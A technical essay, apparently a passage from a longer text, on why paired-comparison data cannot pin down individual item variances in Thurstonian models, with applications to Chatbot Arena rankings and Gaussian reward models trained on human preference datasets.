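Suppose that on each occasion the same amount M, such as an effect of the judge's mood, is added to every item's latent utility. M may be related to the items' own fluctuations. It cancels out of every difference, so it doesn't affect any choice, but it does change the variances. M increases item i's variance if it tends to be high when item i is high, and can reduce that variance if it tends to be low at those times.

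The covariance matrix Σ makes this precise. It is a table with the items' variances on its diagonal and their covariances (ρσiσj for items i and j) everywhere else. Define di as the covariance of item i with M plus half the variance of M. Adding M then raises the variance of item i by 2di and the covariance of items i and j by di + dj. In matrix notation, with 1 for a column of ones and a prime for turning a column into a row, Σ becomes

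Σ + d1′ + 1d′

The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. If each item i's variance grows by 2di and the covariance of each pair i and j grows by di + dj, then the sum and twice the covariance both grow by 2di + 2dj, and the variance of the difference stays the same. This works for any numbers d that leave a possible covariance matrix.

Two models are equivalent if they have different parameters but give the same probability to every possible observation. Tsai (2000), in *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Ranking Models*, sorted the covariance matrices of ranking models into equivalence classes and worked out the full classes for Case III and Case V. Tsai (2003), in *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Paired Comparison Models Under Multiple Judgment*, extended the analysis to experiments in which each judge compares all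 the pairs. Mosteller's finding that Case V allows equal correlations is the special case in which d is the same for every item.

In a small example, Cattelan starts with three uncorrelated items with variances of 1, which is Case V, and sets d to −1/8, 1/4 and 1/8.

| | Original | Equivalent model |
|---|---|---|
| Variances of items 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.75, 1.5, 1.25 |
| Covariances of 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.125, 0, 0.375 |
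| Variances of the differences 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 |

Items 1 and 2 are equally variable in the original model, but item 2 is twice as variable as item 1 in the equivalent model. The two models have the same means and assign the same probability to every choice.

### The equal-variance twin

The same method can remove unequal variances altogether. Take any Case III model and choose d so that every variance becomes the same number c. This requires di = (c − σi²)/2. The covariance of items i and j, which was zero, becomes di + dj, and dividing it by c gives the correlation:

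ρij = 1 − (σi² + σj²)/(2c)

The result is an equal-variance model with the same means and choice probabilities as the Case III model, but with correlations in place of unequal variances. The number c must be large enough for the correlations to be possible, and any c above a quarter of the sum of the original variances is sufficient.

The table shows four equivalent accounts of the three-item example. All of them keep the means at 1, 0.5 and 0.

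| Account | Standard deviation of A | Standard deviation of B and of C | Correlation of A with B and with C | Correlation of B with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case III | 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Twin with c = 9 | 3 | 3 | 0.498 | 0.996 |
| Twin with c = 4.5 | 2.12 | 2.12 | −0.004 | 0.991 |
| A never varies | 0 | 3.01 | None | 0.996 |

In the first account, A is divisive, while everyone agrees about B and C. In the twin with c = 4.5, people disagree about all three items equally. Their opinions of A are almost unrelated to their opinions of B and C, but anyone who likes B also likes C. This is plausible if B and C are two bland answers to a political question. In the last account, A has no variance at all. No number of comparisons can determine whether A is divisive or people judge B and C alike.

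Adding items doesn't remove the problem, because Case III models of every size have such a twin. When Case V fits badly and Case III fits well, we can therefore reject the combination of equal variances and zero correlations, but not equal variances alone. With three or more items, assuming zero correlations picks out one member of each class, because a second member with zero correlations would need di + dj = 0 for every pair, which only d = 0 satisfies. That choice rests entirely on the assumption, since every member of the class fits the data equally well.

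### When each judge compares every pair

So far, each proportion could have come from a different group of people. If the same people judge all the pairs, we can also see how their votes on different pairs are correlated. In the three-item example, we would see that almost everyone who prefers A to B also prefers A to C, because the differences A − B and A − C have a correlation of 0.996. Seven items give 21 pairs and 210 such correlations.

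Thurstone's original model needs a small change before it can describe such data. If a judge's opinion of each item stays fixed throughout the session, the judge can never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but real judges sometimes do. In 1987 the psychologist Yoshio Takane added a separate random error to each comparison, which makes these cycles possible.

The joint data remove the need to assume zero correlations, but they still don't determine each item's variance. A full covariance matrix for n items contains n(n + 1)/2 distinct numbers. Subtracting the n free numbers in d and the free choice of unit leaves n(n − 1)/2 − 1 that the data can determine. These correspond to the independent ratios between the variances of the n(n − 1)/2 differences. For example, the data can show that people disagree five times as much about how A compares with B as about how C compares with D, but not how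 much of the disagreement about A and B comes from each item.

To obtain definite numbers, an analyst must impose n + 2 constraints: one for the zero of the scale, n to replace d, and one for the unit. The choice of constraints affects what the fitted numbers appear to show. In *Structural Equation Modeling of Paired-Comparison and Ranking Data*, Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt (2005) asked 294 Spanish students to compare all 21 pairs of seven small cars. They set the last car's mean to zero, its covariances with the other cars to zero, and the variances of the first and last cars to 1. The fitted variances then ranged from 0.47 for the Opel Corsa to 1.60 for the Nissan Micra.

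These figures depend on the stipulation that opinions of the last car, the Volkswagen Polo, were unrelated to opinions of any other car. With different constraints, all seven variances could be equal and the fit would be exactly the same, so the figures are not evidence that the Micra divided opinion more than three times as much as the Corsa. Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt warn that the estimates have meaning only relative to the values they fixed.

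Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández (2007), in *Identification and Small Sample Estimation of Thurstone's Unrestricted Model for Paired Comparisons*, chose constraints that are easier to interpret. They set every variance to 1, so the fitted covariances are correlations, and made the first item's correlations with the others add up to 1. Their data came from 96 female students, who compared three former First Ladies and three athletes in a repeat of the celebrity experiment described in the previous section.

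In the first solution, opinions about Nancy Reagan and Hillary Clinton had a correlation of −0.37. Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández then replaced every correlation ρ with 1.1ρ − 0.1, which yields an equivalent model, and this correlation became −0.51. They preferred the second solution because it better matched their expectations. The speed skater Bonnie Blair had statistically significant positive correlations with four of the other five women in the first solution and with none in the second. A correlation of 0.04 between Reagan and the athlete Jackie Joyner-Kersee became −0.05, so even the sign of a correlation can depend on the constraint.

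The relative sizes of the difference variances are the same in both solutions. With all item variances equal to 1, the variance of a difference is 2(1 − ρ). Across the students, this variance is about five times as large for Reagan versus Clinton as for Reagan versus Barbara Bush. If the item variances really are equal, the order of the correlations can also be trusted, because changing from one solution to the other never reverses it.

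We can't tell from this model whether any of the six women was especially divisive, because it assumes that their variances are equal. Clinton's correlations with the other five were all negative, from −0.19 to −0.56, which suggests that people who admired her disliked the others. But if we apply Tsai's rule with d = 0.362 for Clinton and 0 for everyone else, her variance rises to 1.72 and her correlations shrink to between −0.15 and 0.13. This version fits the 96 students' answers equally well, and in it Clinton divides opinion more than the others do, while opinions of her have little to do with opinions of them.

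Some constraints restrict the model itself instead of only choosing among equivalent versions of it. Maydeu-Olivares fixed the variance of every difference at 1 in earlier work, but later found in *Thurstonian covariance and correlation structures for multiple judgment paired comparison data* that this added 20 unnecessary restrictions for seven items, and explained why the fitted error variances often came out negative. Fixing the error variance can also make the model unable to match the data. Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández describe three items with correlations of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 and an error variance of 0.1. If an analyst sets the error variance to 1 and keeps the item variances at 1, matching the data would require correlations of −3, −5 and −6, but a correlation cannot be below −1.

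### The same problem in chatbot rankings

The problem also arises with very large datasets. Ameli and colleagues fitted Thurstone's model with covariances to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares answers from two chatbots. By September 2024 the data contained almost 1.4 million comparisons among 129 chatbots, covering 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs. The items here are whole chatbots, so a chatbot's variance would describe how much its performance varies from one comparison to the next.

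Their model gives each chatbot its own variance and adds a few shared factors that produce correlations. They prove that Σ and Σ + v1′ + 1v′ give the same likelihood for any vector v, which is Tsai's result. They therefore don't interpret the individual variances. Instead, they use S, the matrix of the variances of the differences, which is the same for all these matrices. They derive distances between chatbots from S and group the chatbots into tiers.

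I think this is the right choice, but S also depends on an assumption. Each vote gives information only about the gap between two means divided by the standard deviation of the difference. If the correlations were free, we could widen a gap and increase its standard deviation by the same proportion. In the three-item example, with A's mean at 1 and C's at 0, B's mean could then lie anywhere from about 0.46 to 0.55, and each value would give a different S. Ameli and colleagues avoid this because their factors describe all 8,256 difference variances with about 500 numbers. Their S is therefore unique only if that simplified structure is right.

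The assumptions about covariance also affect the ranking. Ameli and colleagues compared 30 versions of their models and found that the rankings fell into groups mainly according to whether the model included covariances. Among the models that did, those with no shared factors, which amount to Case III with a logistic curve, formed a different group from those with three shared factors. The top chatbots kept their places in all the rankings compared, but the lower ones moved more. A better treatment of ties improved the fit much more than changing the covariance assumptions did.

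### Is independence a reasonable assumption?

A defender of Case III can reply that every statistical model needs assumptions and that zero correlation is often a sensible one. Thurstone thought contrast and a generous mood could each produce a correlation, but he expected contrast to weaken as the items get closer in quality. A generous mood is harmless if it adds the same amount to every item, because it is then a case of M and cancels out. Case III therefore requires only that the fluctuations be independent after removing some common amount.

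This helps most when one person judges the same items many times. When many people each judge once, correlations also come from their lasting tastes. Someone who likes short answers will favor all of them, and that preference doesn't cancel when a short answer is compared with a long one. Thurstone's arguments about mood and contrast don't cover this kind of correlation.

Data from judges who compare every pair can at least show when the assumption is wrong. In the car study, Case III fitted badly, with a misfit statistic of 390 on 198 degrees of freedom. The unrestricted model's statistic was 168 on 184, well within what chance would produce. Case III gives the same predictions as every other model in its class, so this result rules out the whole class. No choice of d could therefore make opinions of the seven cars independent.

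A good fit is weaker evidence. Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt also had 57 psychology students rank four career areas, and Case V fitted well. They then produced an equivalent model, which fits equally well but has variances of 1.6, 3, 1.6 and 3.2 and correlations between all the areas. They concluded that the data were consistent with independent preferences but couldn't establish them without additional data. Judgments of single items can provide such data.

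More varied items can also make independence more believable. Suppose we add a fourth item, D, to the three-item example, with little in common with B or C and a mean 0.5 below B's. If A is divisive and D is an ordinary item like B, B should beat D about 96% of the time. If instead people disagree equally about every item but judge B and C alike, B should beat D only about 57% of the time. A result of 57% would count against Case III, because a D variable enough to explain it would also make A's comparisons with D much noisier than the equal-variance explanation predicts. A result of 96% could still be explained with equal variances if people judge B, C and D all alike, but that becomes harder to believe with each new item that has nothing obvious in common with the others.

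## Does preference data determine the variance in a reward model?

Under Case III, comparisons can determine the ratios between variances because each item is compared with several others. According to Sun and colleagues, the average chatbot in Chatbot Arena has more than 26,000 matches. But an answer in a reward-modelling dataset is compared with only a few other answers, all to the same prompt.

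### What the datasets contain

A typical example is HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset built at NVIDIA (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Each sample has a conversation and two possible replies written by different language models. Three to five annotators each choose the better reply and say whether it is slightly better, better or much better.

The table compares it with three other datasets. HH is Anthropic's collection of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments. MultiPref has four votes on each pair, and *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) used it to study the strength of preferences. For Community Alignment, which comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), people in five countries picked the best of four answers.

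| Dataset | Comparisons | Answers per prompt | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 169,352 | 2 | 1 per prompt |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | 2 | 3 to 5 per pair |
| MultiPref | 10,461 | 2 per pair, about two pairs per prompt | 4 per pair |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 4 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

More answers per prompt don't always give more kinds of comparison. The dataset in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) has 2,243 prompts, nearly all with one accepted answer and two or three rejected ones. It pairs the accepted answer with each rejected one but never pairs two rejected answers.

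Some developers also remove disagreement before they release the data. Wang and colleagues keep the three annotations that agree most with each other, and drop the sample if even these differ by more than two points. They think such a split suggests that the task was too subjective or that annotators missed something. This filtering is sensible for an ordinary reward model, but it removes many of the answers that a variance is supposed to identify.

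### A zero and a unit for every prompt

The two changes that comparisons cannot detect, adding a constant b to every mean and multiplying all the means and standard deviations by a positive constant c, make up Proposition 1 of Fang and colleagues. In the proposition, b and c are the same for all prompts. But if annotators only ever compare answers to the same prompt, each prompt can have its own constants, b(x) and c(x). For two answers to prompt x, the standardised gap becomes

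[(c(x)r1 + b(x)) − (c(x)r2 + b(x))] / √(c(x)²s1² + c(x)²s2²) = (r1 − r2) / √(s1² + s2²)

Both constants cancel, regardless of their values on other prompts. Each prompt therefore has its own zero and unit, which the preference data don't determine.

For example, suppose a model gives standard deviations of 2 to two condolence messages and 1 to two explanations of a tax rule, so that the condolence messages have four times the variance. If we halve the means and standard deviations of the condolence messages, all four answers have a variance of 1 and every predicted vote stays the same. The comparisons alone therefore can't show that people disagree more about condolence messages than about tax explanations, which is something a developer would want to learn from the variance.

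Ordinary reward models also have the first problem. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a Bradley-Terry reward has an arbitrary zero on each prompt. These models avoid the second problem only by assuming the same variance everywhere.

That assumption is doubtful too. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) analysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. One step of objective difference changed the log-odds of a correct choice by 0.45 for the least sensitive participant and by 2.70 for the most sensitive, a factor of six. If each prompt has a single annotator, as in HH, such differences between people become differences in the unit between prompts. Xing shows that a vote depends only on the product of the gap and the judge's sensitivity, so it can't separate the two.

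Comparisons between answers to different prompts would link the prompts' scales. Sun and colleagues argue for collecting such comparisons and see no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to one prompt.

### Two answers always fit

For a single pair of answers, any two variances can reproduce any share of votes strictly between 0 and 1, because the gap between the means can widen or narrow to compensate. Each prompt has different answers, so this gap can be set separately for each prompt. With two answers per prompt, an equal-variance model can therefore reproduce any set of preference probabilities exactly, even if some answers are highly divisive, and so can a model with any other set of variances. With only one vote per pair, the observed share is 0 or 1 and the fit keeps improving as the gap grows, so the data don't determine a finite gap either.

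Xing shows that the Bradley-Terry model can fit a set of probabilities exactly if and only if the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons, such as A against B, B against C and C against A. A prompt has no loop if it has only two answers, if one accepted answer is compared only with several rejected ones, or if it has only two pairs. Three answers compared in all pairs form one loop, and four answers compared in all pairs form three independent loops.

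When items recur across comparisons, the compared pairs can form loops, which make a real test possible. Xing used Chatbot Arena votes on 32 chatbots, whose 74 compared pairs contain 43 independent loops, and rejected the Bradley-Terry model at the 1% level, although the misfit was small. The misfit could have several causes, because the votes came from many prompts and people.

Community Alignment seems more promising, since it has four answers per prompt and sometimes ten or more annotators. But a common way of preparing such data makes the log-odds around each loop always add up to zero. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) replaces each choice among four answers with three pairs, in which the chosen answer beats each of the others, turning 3,144 choices into 9,432 comparisons. Suppose 12 annotators see the same four answers and choose A six times, B three times, C twice and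 D once. After the replacement, A beats B in 6 of 9 comparisons, B beats C in 3 of 5, and A beats C in 6 of 8. The log-odds are ln 2, ln 1.5 and ln 3, and the first two add up exactly to the third.

The same thing happens with any counts, as long as each answer is chosen at least once. The share for any two answers depends only on how often people chose each, so a Bradley-Terry model whose scores are the logarithms of the counts fits perfectly. To learn more, a developer would have to offer different subsets of the same answers. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) shows that best-of-three choices, combined with pairs, can determine how the differences between answers vary and correlate. Even then, Tsai's equivalence result means that the data can't determine the variance of each single answer.

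### What the network adds

Despite all this freedom, a trained Gaussian reward model does output one definite variance per answer. It can't choose the variances prompt by prompt, because the same parameters produce all of them. The two heads in Fang and colleagues' design take the language model's list of features, ψ, and compute

r = w_r · ψ and s² = softplus(w_v · ψ), where softplus(t) = ln(1 + e^t)

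The weights w_r and w_v are the same for every prompt.

This is a strong restriction if the features are fixed. Doubling all the means for one prompt would require different weights for that prompt, but the model has only one set, so in general the separate units disappear. Liu and colleagues note that fitting a Bradley-Terry model with fixed features amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features, so a feature with the same value for both answers has no effect. But the variances add, so a feature of the prompt, such as whether it is about politics, can raise both variances and bring the predicted vote closer to even.

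But training normally adjusts the whole language model, including the features. A flexible enough network could learn features that double the means and standard deviations on one kind of prompt and leave the others alone. Several things other than the votes then influence which of the equally good solutions training reaches:

- **Smoothness.** Similar texts tend to produce similar features, and so similar means and variances.
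- **Initialisation.** If w_v starts near zero, every answer starts with a variance of about ln 2 = 0.69, which is an equal-variance model. The derivative of the standardised gap with respect to either variance is proportional to the gap itself, so pairs with nearly equal means hardly change the variances at first.
- **Regularisation.** Penalties on large weights limit how far the variances can spread apart. Stopping early has a similar effect. Fang and colleagues trained for only one or two passes through the data and kept the version that did best on held-out examples.

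This kind of generalisation can supply information that the comparisons lack, at least for the means. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used reward models to select the best 30% of answers from a pool covering many prompts, so each prompt's zero affected which answers were selected. It then adjusted every score by subtracting the average score of some reference answers to the same prompt. This can't change any ranking within a prompt, but for three models trained on pairwise preferences, it lowered the average helpfulness of the selected answers by 0.15 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The zeros these models learned were therefore informative, although the training comparisons did not determine them.

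The selections could have been better. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, training on the average human rating of each prompt's answers improved the selection by 0.18 points over Bradley-Terry training. The experiments provide no information about the unit, which is what matters for comparing variances.

Retraining one configuration of the small models also changed the order of 15% to 19% of the pairs within prompts. The comparisons constrain that order directly and the variances much less, so I expect the variances to change at least as much between runs.

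### Features that act like repeated items

The best argument that variances can be learned from comparisons is that different answers share features. Thousands of answers contain a joke, a refusal or a factual error, so each of these features can serve as a repeated item even though the answers themselves don't recur.

Suppose a reward model has learned to recognise errors and jokes, and annotators vote as follows on pairs in which one answer has one fewer error than the other.

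| Pair | Share preferring the more accurate answer |
|---|---|
| Neither answer contains a joke | 76% |
| Only the more accurate answer contains a joke | 70% |
| Only the less accurate answer contains a joke | 64% |

With equal variances, a joke can only add or subtract a fixed amount of value, so the drop from 76% to 70% would mean that jokes lower an answer's value. A joke in the less accurate answer should then raise the more accurate answer's share of the vote to 81%. The actual share is 64%, so jokes make the vote closer whichever answer contains them.

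The standardised gaps are 0.707 when neither answer contains a joke, and 0.537 and 0.358 when one does. The value of the joke cancels when we average the last two, which gives 0.447. The combined spread is therefore 0.707/0.447 = 1.58 times as large with a joke, and the combined variance is 2.5 times as large. If plain answers have a variance of 1, the combined variance rises from 2 to 5, so answers with jokes have a variance of 4.

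Every prompt in this calculation has only two answers, and no answer appears twice, so I think it is a good reply to the claim that we can never learn anything about variance from two-answer data. Kaufmann and colleagues make a similar point about ordinary reward models, which without other signals must learn how strong a preference is entirely by generalising between comparisons. But the calculation depends on assumptions that we can't fully check using the votes.

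### When the features mislead

The first assumption is that the means and variances are the same functions of the features everywhere. In the example, avoiding an error must be worth the same whether or not an answer contains a joke. If it is worth 0.63 instead of 1 when one answer contains a joke, and the joke itself is worth 0.13, then equal variances of 1 produce the same three percentages. This could happen if jokes distract annotators from errors. Xing stresses that annotators may split almost evenly because they failed to notice a large difference, and a Gaussian reward model could represent that failure as a high variance.

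A joke may divide raters in a condolence message but not in a party invitation. The network can learn a separate variance for each context, but the more contexts it distinguishes, the fewer examples it has for each.

Features can also be proxies for the annotators. In HelpSteer3-Preference, one company supplied the annotators for English and coding tasks, and another supplied them for other languages. The second group hedged more often, and its average preferences clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. If a network gives non-English answers a higher variance, the cause could be the answers, the prompts or the company that supplied the annotators.

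The second assumption is that opinions of different answers are independent. Without it, the joke example could also be described by a model in which every answer has a variance of 4. In this model, opinions of two plain answers have a correlation of 0.75, opinions of a plain answer and a joking one have a correlation of 0.375, and opinions of two joking answers are uncorrelated. These correlations are quite plausible, since plain answers to the same prompt are often much the same. More prompts would not help distinguish this model from the original, because the two predict identical votes.

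Zhang and colleagues provide evidence that answers are this similar. They drew four answers at a time from each of 21 language models and found that in 60% to 80% of cases, none of the four expressed traditional values, or none expressed survival values (an emphasis on economic and physical security). In reply to one of their example prompts, "I'm struggling with a loss", some users want a religious answer and others a secular one. If both answers are secular, a religious user may dislike them equally, and no one could tell that from the vote. For Community Alignment, they asked one model to write several answers representing diverse values, which makes such disagreements easier to see.

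The third assumption is that the normal curve correctly converts standardised gaps into vote shares. Suppose all variances are equal but one vote in ten is a coin toss by a careless annotator. A true standardised gap of 2 should give the better answer 97.7% of the votes, but the observed share is 93%, which corresponds to a gap of 1.47. A true gap of 0.5 shrinks only to 0.45. If the means are right, the combined variance appears 1.85 times too large for the first pair but only 1.25 times too large for the second. The network could therefore learn that very good and very bad answers are divisive, when the extra disagreement came from careless annotators.

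Discarding pairs whose votes split evenly, as Fang and colleagues do, can bend the curve in the opposite direction. If four annotators vote on each pair and 60% of the population prefers the first answer, its average share of the votes among the surviving pairs is 65%. If 75% prefer it, the average share is 82%. This stretches the standardised gap by a factor of 1.55 in the first case and 1.34 in the second, so it isn't just a change of unit. If annotators can't vote for a tie, three or five of them can't split evenly, so the distortion also depends on how many people judged each pair.

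Errors in the curve are especially hard to notice when they make the variance rise or fall steadily with quality, because comparisons barely constrain that pattern even when items recur. A network can also learn such a relationship easily, because its two heads take the same features as input. When Fang and colleagues trained a Gaussian reward model on comparisons alone, its means and standard deviations were strongly correlated.

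## How are the variances estimated, and how precise are the estimates?

Even under assumptions that make a variance identifiable, votes provide information about it only through how often the weaker answer wins. The choice probability limits how precisely any method can estimate the variance, and this limit makes it easier to judge the methods statisticians have tried since the 1930s.

### What can one vote contribute?

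Suppose the difference between two answers' latent utilities has a known mean Δ and an unknown standard deviation s. Estimating ln s is convenient because an error of 0.1 in ln s is an error of about 10% in s, whatever the unit.

The better answer wins with probability Φ(z), where z = Δ/s. If ln s rises by a small amount ε, z falls by zε and the probability falls by zφ(z)ε, where φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z. A single vote has variance Φ(z)(1 − Φ(z)). The Fisher information in one vote is the square of the slope divided by this variance:

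I(z) = z²φ(z)² / (Φ(z)(1 − Φ(z)))

With n independent votes, the standard error of the best estimate of ln s is about 1/√(n × I(z)).

| z | Expected share for the better answer | Information per vote | Votes needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 0.2 | 57.9% | 0.025 | 4,000 |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 0.145 | 690 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 0.439 | 230 |
| 1.57 | 94.2% | 0.608 | 160 |
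| 2 | 97.7% | 0.524 | 190 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.131 | 760 |

At z = 0 the vote splits evenly whatever the value of s, so an evenly split pair provides no information about its own variance. (It does show that the means are equal, which helps when the same answers also meet other opponents.) When z is far from 0, upsets are so rare that it takes many votes to estimate how often they happen. The most informative pairs have a clear favourite that loses about one vote in seventeen. This is awkward for reward models, because the close votes that a variance is supposed to explain contribute least to estimating it.

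If we could observe the latent utilities directly, each observed difference would carry an information of 2, and 50 of them would give the same standard error of 0.1. A vote at z = 0.2 carries about one eightieth as much information as one observed difference.

The table also understates the problem, because s describes a pair of answers and a developer wants the variance of one. Suppose the two answers have equal variances, and we know one variance but have to estimate the other. A standard error of 0.1 in ln s then becomes 0.2 in the log of the other answer's standard deviation and 0.4 in the log of its variance. After 230 votes at z = 1, with everything else known, the estimate of a variance whose true value is 1 could easily fall between 0.5 and 2.2.

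In practice we don't know the means either, and how many extra votes we need as a result depends on the opponents. Suppose an item of unknown mean and spread meets reference items whose means and spreads we know, and all the true spreads are equal. If half the opponents are stronger (z = −1) and half are weaker (z = 1), we need no extra votes. A higher mean raises the item's share against both groups, while a larger spread pulls both shares towards 50%, so we can distinguish the two effects. About 910 votes then give a standard error of 0.1 for the log of the item's standard deviation. If all the opponents are weaker, half at z = 0.5 and half at z = 1.5, the same precision takes about 4,350 votes. If all the opponents are at the same z, we can't estimate the spread with any number of votes.

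That last case includes any answer with a single opponent, so a reward model has to pool votes across answers with similar features. A dataset of 40,000 pairs with three votes each would be roughly the size of HelpSteer3-Preference. If every pair had z = 0.5 and we knew all the means, those 120,000 votes would be enough to estimate ln s to within 0.1 for about 170 kinds of pair. That is enough for coarse categories such as "medical advice" or "jokes", but far too few to estimate a separate variance for each answer.

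### Calculating spreads by hand

Five years after publishing the law, Thurstone described in *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* how to calculate approximate spreads with little more than a probability table. His data came from 250 pupils at a Chicago high school. For each of the 78 pairs that can be formed from 13 nationalities or races, the pupils chose the group they would rather associate with.

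He converted each proportion into a standardised gap, then calculated V for each group, the standard deviation of its gaps with all the other groups. A large spread shrinks all of a group's gaps towards zero, which makes its V small. Under the linear approximation behind Case IV, with the average spread as the unit, V is roughly proportional to 1/(1 + σ), where σ is the group's spread. For the English, V was 0.426, and the constant that makes the thirteen spreads average 1 was 0.985, so σ = 0.985/0.426 − 1 = 1.31.

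The shortcut treats every opponent's spread as close to 1, so it becomes less accurate as the spreads differ more. Even so, the average discrepancy between observed and predicted proportions fell from 3.55 percentage points under Case V to 2.49 under Case III, a drop of 30%. If Case V had been true, the twelve extra free parameters would have lowered the discrepancy by only about a tenth. The extra parameters alone therefore probably don't explain the improvement, although correlated opinions could also have produced it.

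Thurstone called the errors in the individual values "undoubtedly large" and thought the method gave only the order of magnitude. He still concluded that the pupils' attitudes varied most towards Jews, the group with the largest calculated spread and also the one that Case V fitted worst.

Burros and Gibson (1954), in *A Solution for Case III of the Law of Comparative Judgment*, later removed the requirement that the spreads be nearly equal. They modelled their solution on Thurstone's for Case IV.

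### From least squares to maximum likelihood

Any method that starts by converting proportions into standardised gaps has two weaknesses. A unanimous vote converts to an infinite gap, and lopsided votes give much noisier gaps than close ones. The sampling variance at z = 2 is nearly five times its value at z = 0, so ordinary least squares gives the noisy gaps too much weight.

Maximum likelihood avoids both problems by working with the votes directly. A program adjusts trial values of the means and spreads until the total log-probability of the votes stops rising. J. Arbuckle and J. H. Nugent published a general estimation procedure for Thurstone's law in 1973, and Takane published a maximum-likelihood method for a generalised version in 1980. In *Parameter Estimation for the Thurstone Case III Model*, MacKay and Chaiy (1982) simulated judgments from known parameters and tried to recover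 those parameters using three estimation criteria. They found that the criteria differed significantly in how well they recovered the parameters.

Maximum likelihood can also fail, because the best-fitting spread may be infinite. Suppose item A is compared with a strong opponent and a weak one, and we know that the two opponents have equal spreads. Under Case III, A should win more often against the weak one. If A wins at least as often against the strong one in the data, the likelihood keeps rising as A's spread grows, because only an infinite spread makes the opponent's quality irrelevant. If A's true winning rates are 40% against the strong opponent and 60% against the weak one, this happens about 13% of the time with 20 votes on each pair. Estimated spreads can also shrink to zero. In either case, a computer program will usually stop at some large or small number and report it like any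 other estimate.

### When each judge compares every pair

When judges compare every pair, their votes on different pairs are correlated, which adds information but makes the likelihood hard to compute. A judge comparing seven items votes on 21 pairs, so the votes can form over two million patterns, and the probability of each pattern is an integral over a 21-dimensional normal distribution. Cattelan notes that a change of variables can reduce the dimension to one less than the number of items. For the survey of six universities, the program must still compute 303 five-dimensional integrals each time it tries new parameter values.

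Limited-information estimation avoids these integrals by using only the votes on single pairs and on two pairs at a time. It has three stages:

1. The share of judges who choose the first item of a pair gives that pair's standardised gap.
2. For every two pairs, the share who choose the first item in both gives a tetrachoric correlation. This is the correlation between two underlying normal variables that would produce the observed share.
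3. The program looks for the means, variances and correlations of the items that come closest to reproducing all these numbers.

In the third stage, Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández weight all the numbers equally. Weighting each number by its precision would be better in theory, but those weights have to be estimated, and in small samples they give worse results than equal weights. Standard software for structural equation models, which relate observed answers to unobserved variables, can do the whole calculation in seconds.

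Pairwise likelihood uses the same information in a single stage. It takes the joint probability of a judge's votes on every two pairs, multiplies these probabilities across all judges, and maximises the product. Each probability requires only a two-dimensional integral. The product is not a true likelihood because each vote enters it many times, so the usual formulas would make the standard errors too small. Cattelan instead calculates the standard errors from the variation in the judges' contributions to the pairwise likelihood.

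Simulations show how precise the estimates are when the model is exactly right. Maydeu-Olivares simulated judges who each compared seven items in all 21 pairs, and fixed the items' variances at 1. His model also included Takane's random error in each comparison, with a variance for each pair. When these error variances were constrained to be equal, 100 judges were enough to estimate the means and correlations with a bias of at most 2%. When the program estimated a separate error variance for each pair, even 500 judges were too few, and he concluded that about 1,000 were needed, or 21,000 votes in all. An earlier program that searched for the error variances directly had often failed to converge, and needed over 10,000 judges to do as well as the new one did with 500.

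Cattelan's simulations used four items and 100 judges. In the first, which fixed the item variances, full maximum likelihood, limited-information estimation and pairwise likelihood performed about equally well. In the second, the program also had to estimate how much judges varied in their preference for each item over a reference item, and the methods' performance differed. The table shows one of the three variances from the second simulation alongside the error variances from Maydeu-Olivares.

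| Simulation | Method | True variance | Average estimate | Standard deviation of the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maydeu-Olivares, 500 judges | Limited information | 1 | 1.13 | 0.69 |
| Maydeu-Olivares, 1,000 judges | Limited information | 1 | 1.06 | 0.41 |
| Cattelan, 100 judges | Full likelihood | 4 | 3.98 | 1.75 |
| Cattelan, 100 judges | Pairwise likelihood | 4 | 4.45 | 2.15 |
| Cattelan, 100 judges | Limited information | 4 | 5.34 | 4.48 |

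None of these is the variance of a single item, which such data can't determine, but a Gaussian reward model faces the same difficulty. The errors are also skewed, because a few very large estimates pull the average up. In the last row, the median is 4.37 and the average is 5.34. Confidence intervals for the variances and covariances were somewhat too narrow. Full likelihood gave the best estimates, but the search sometimes stopped at a point that wasn't a maximum.

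The same thing happens with real data. When Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández gave each pair its own error variance in the study of 96 students and six famous women, two of the fifteen estimates came out negative, which is impossible for a variance, so they assumed equal error variances instead. To check the result, they simulated 1,000 new samples of 96 students from the fitted model. The 95% confidence intervals contained the values used in the simulation 92% to 96% of the time. The standard errors are therefore trustworthy if the model is right, but several are very large. For example, the estimated correlation between opinions of Reagan and Clinton is −0.37, with a standard error of 0.29.

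A larger sample from the Catalan police academy shows that we can be confident the variances differ without knowing their values precisely. Maydeu-Olivares analysed the choices of 580 male trainees, who were shown every pair of the adjectives "competent", "orderly", "reliable" and "resolved" and picked the one that described them better. A model with equal error variances fitted poorly, while one with separate variances fitted well. The estimated variances ranged from 0.25 to 4.45, but the largest had a standard error of 1.83, so its true value could plausibly be from about 1 to 8.

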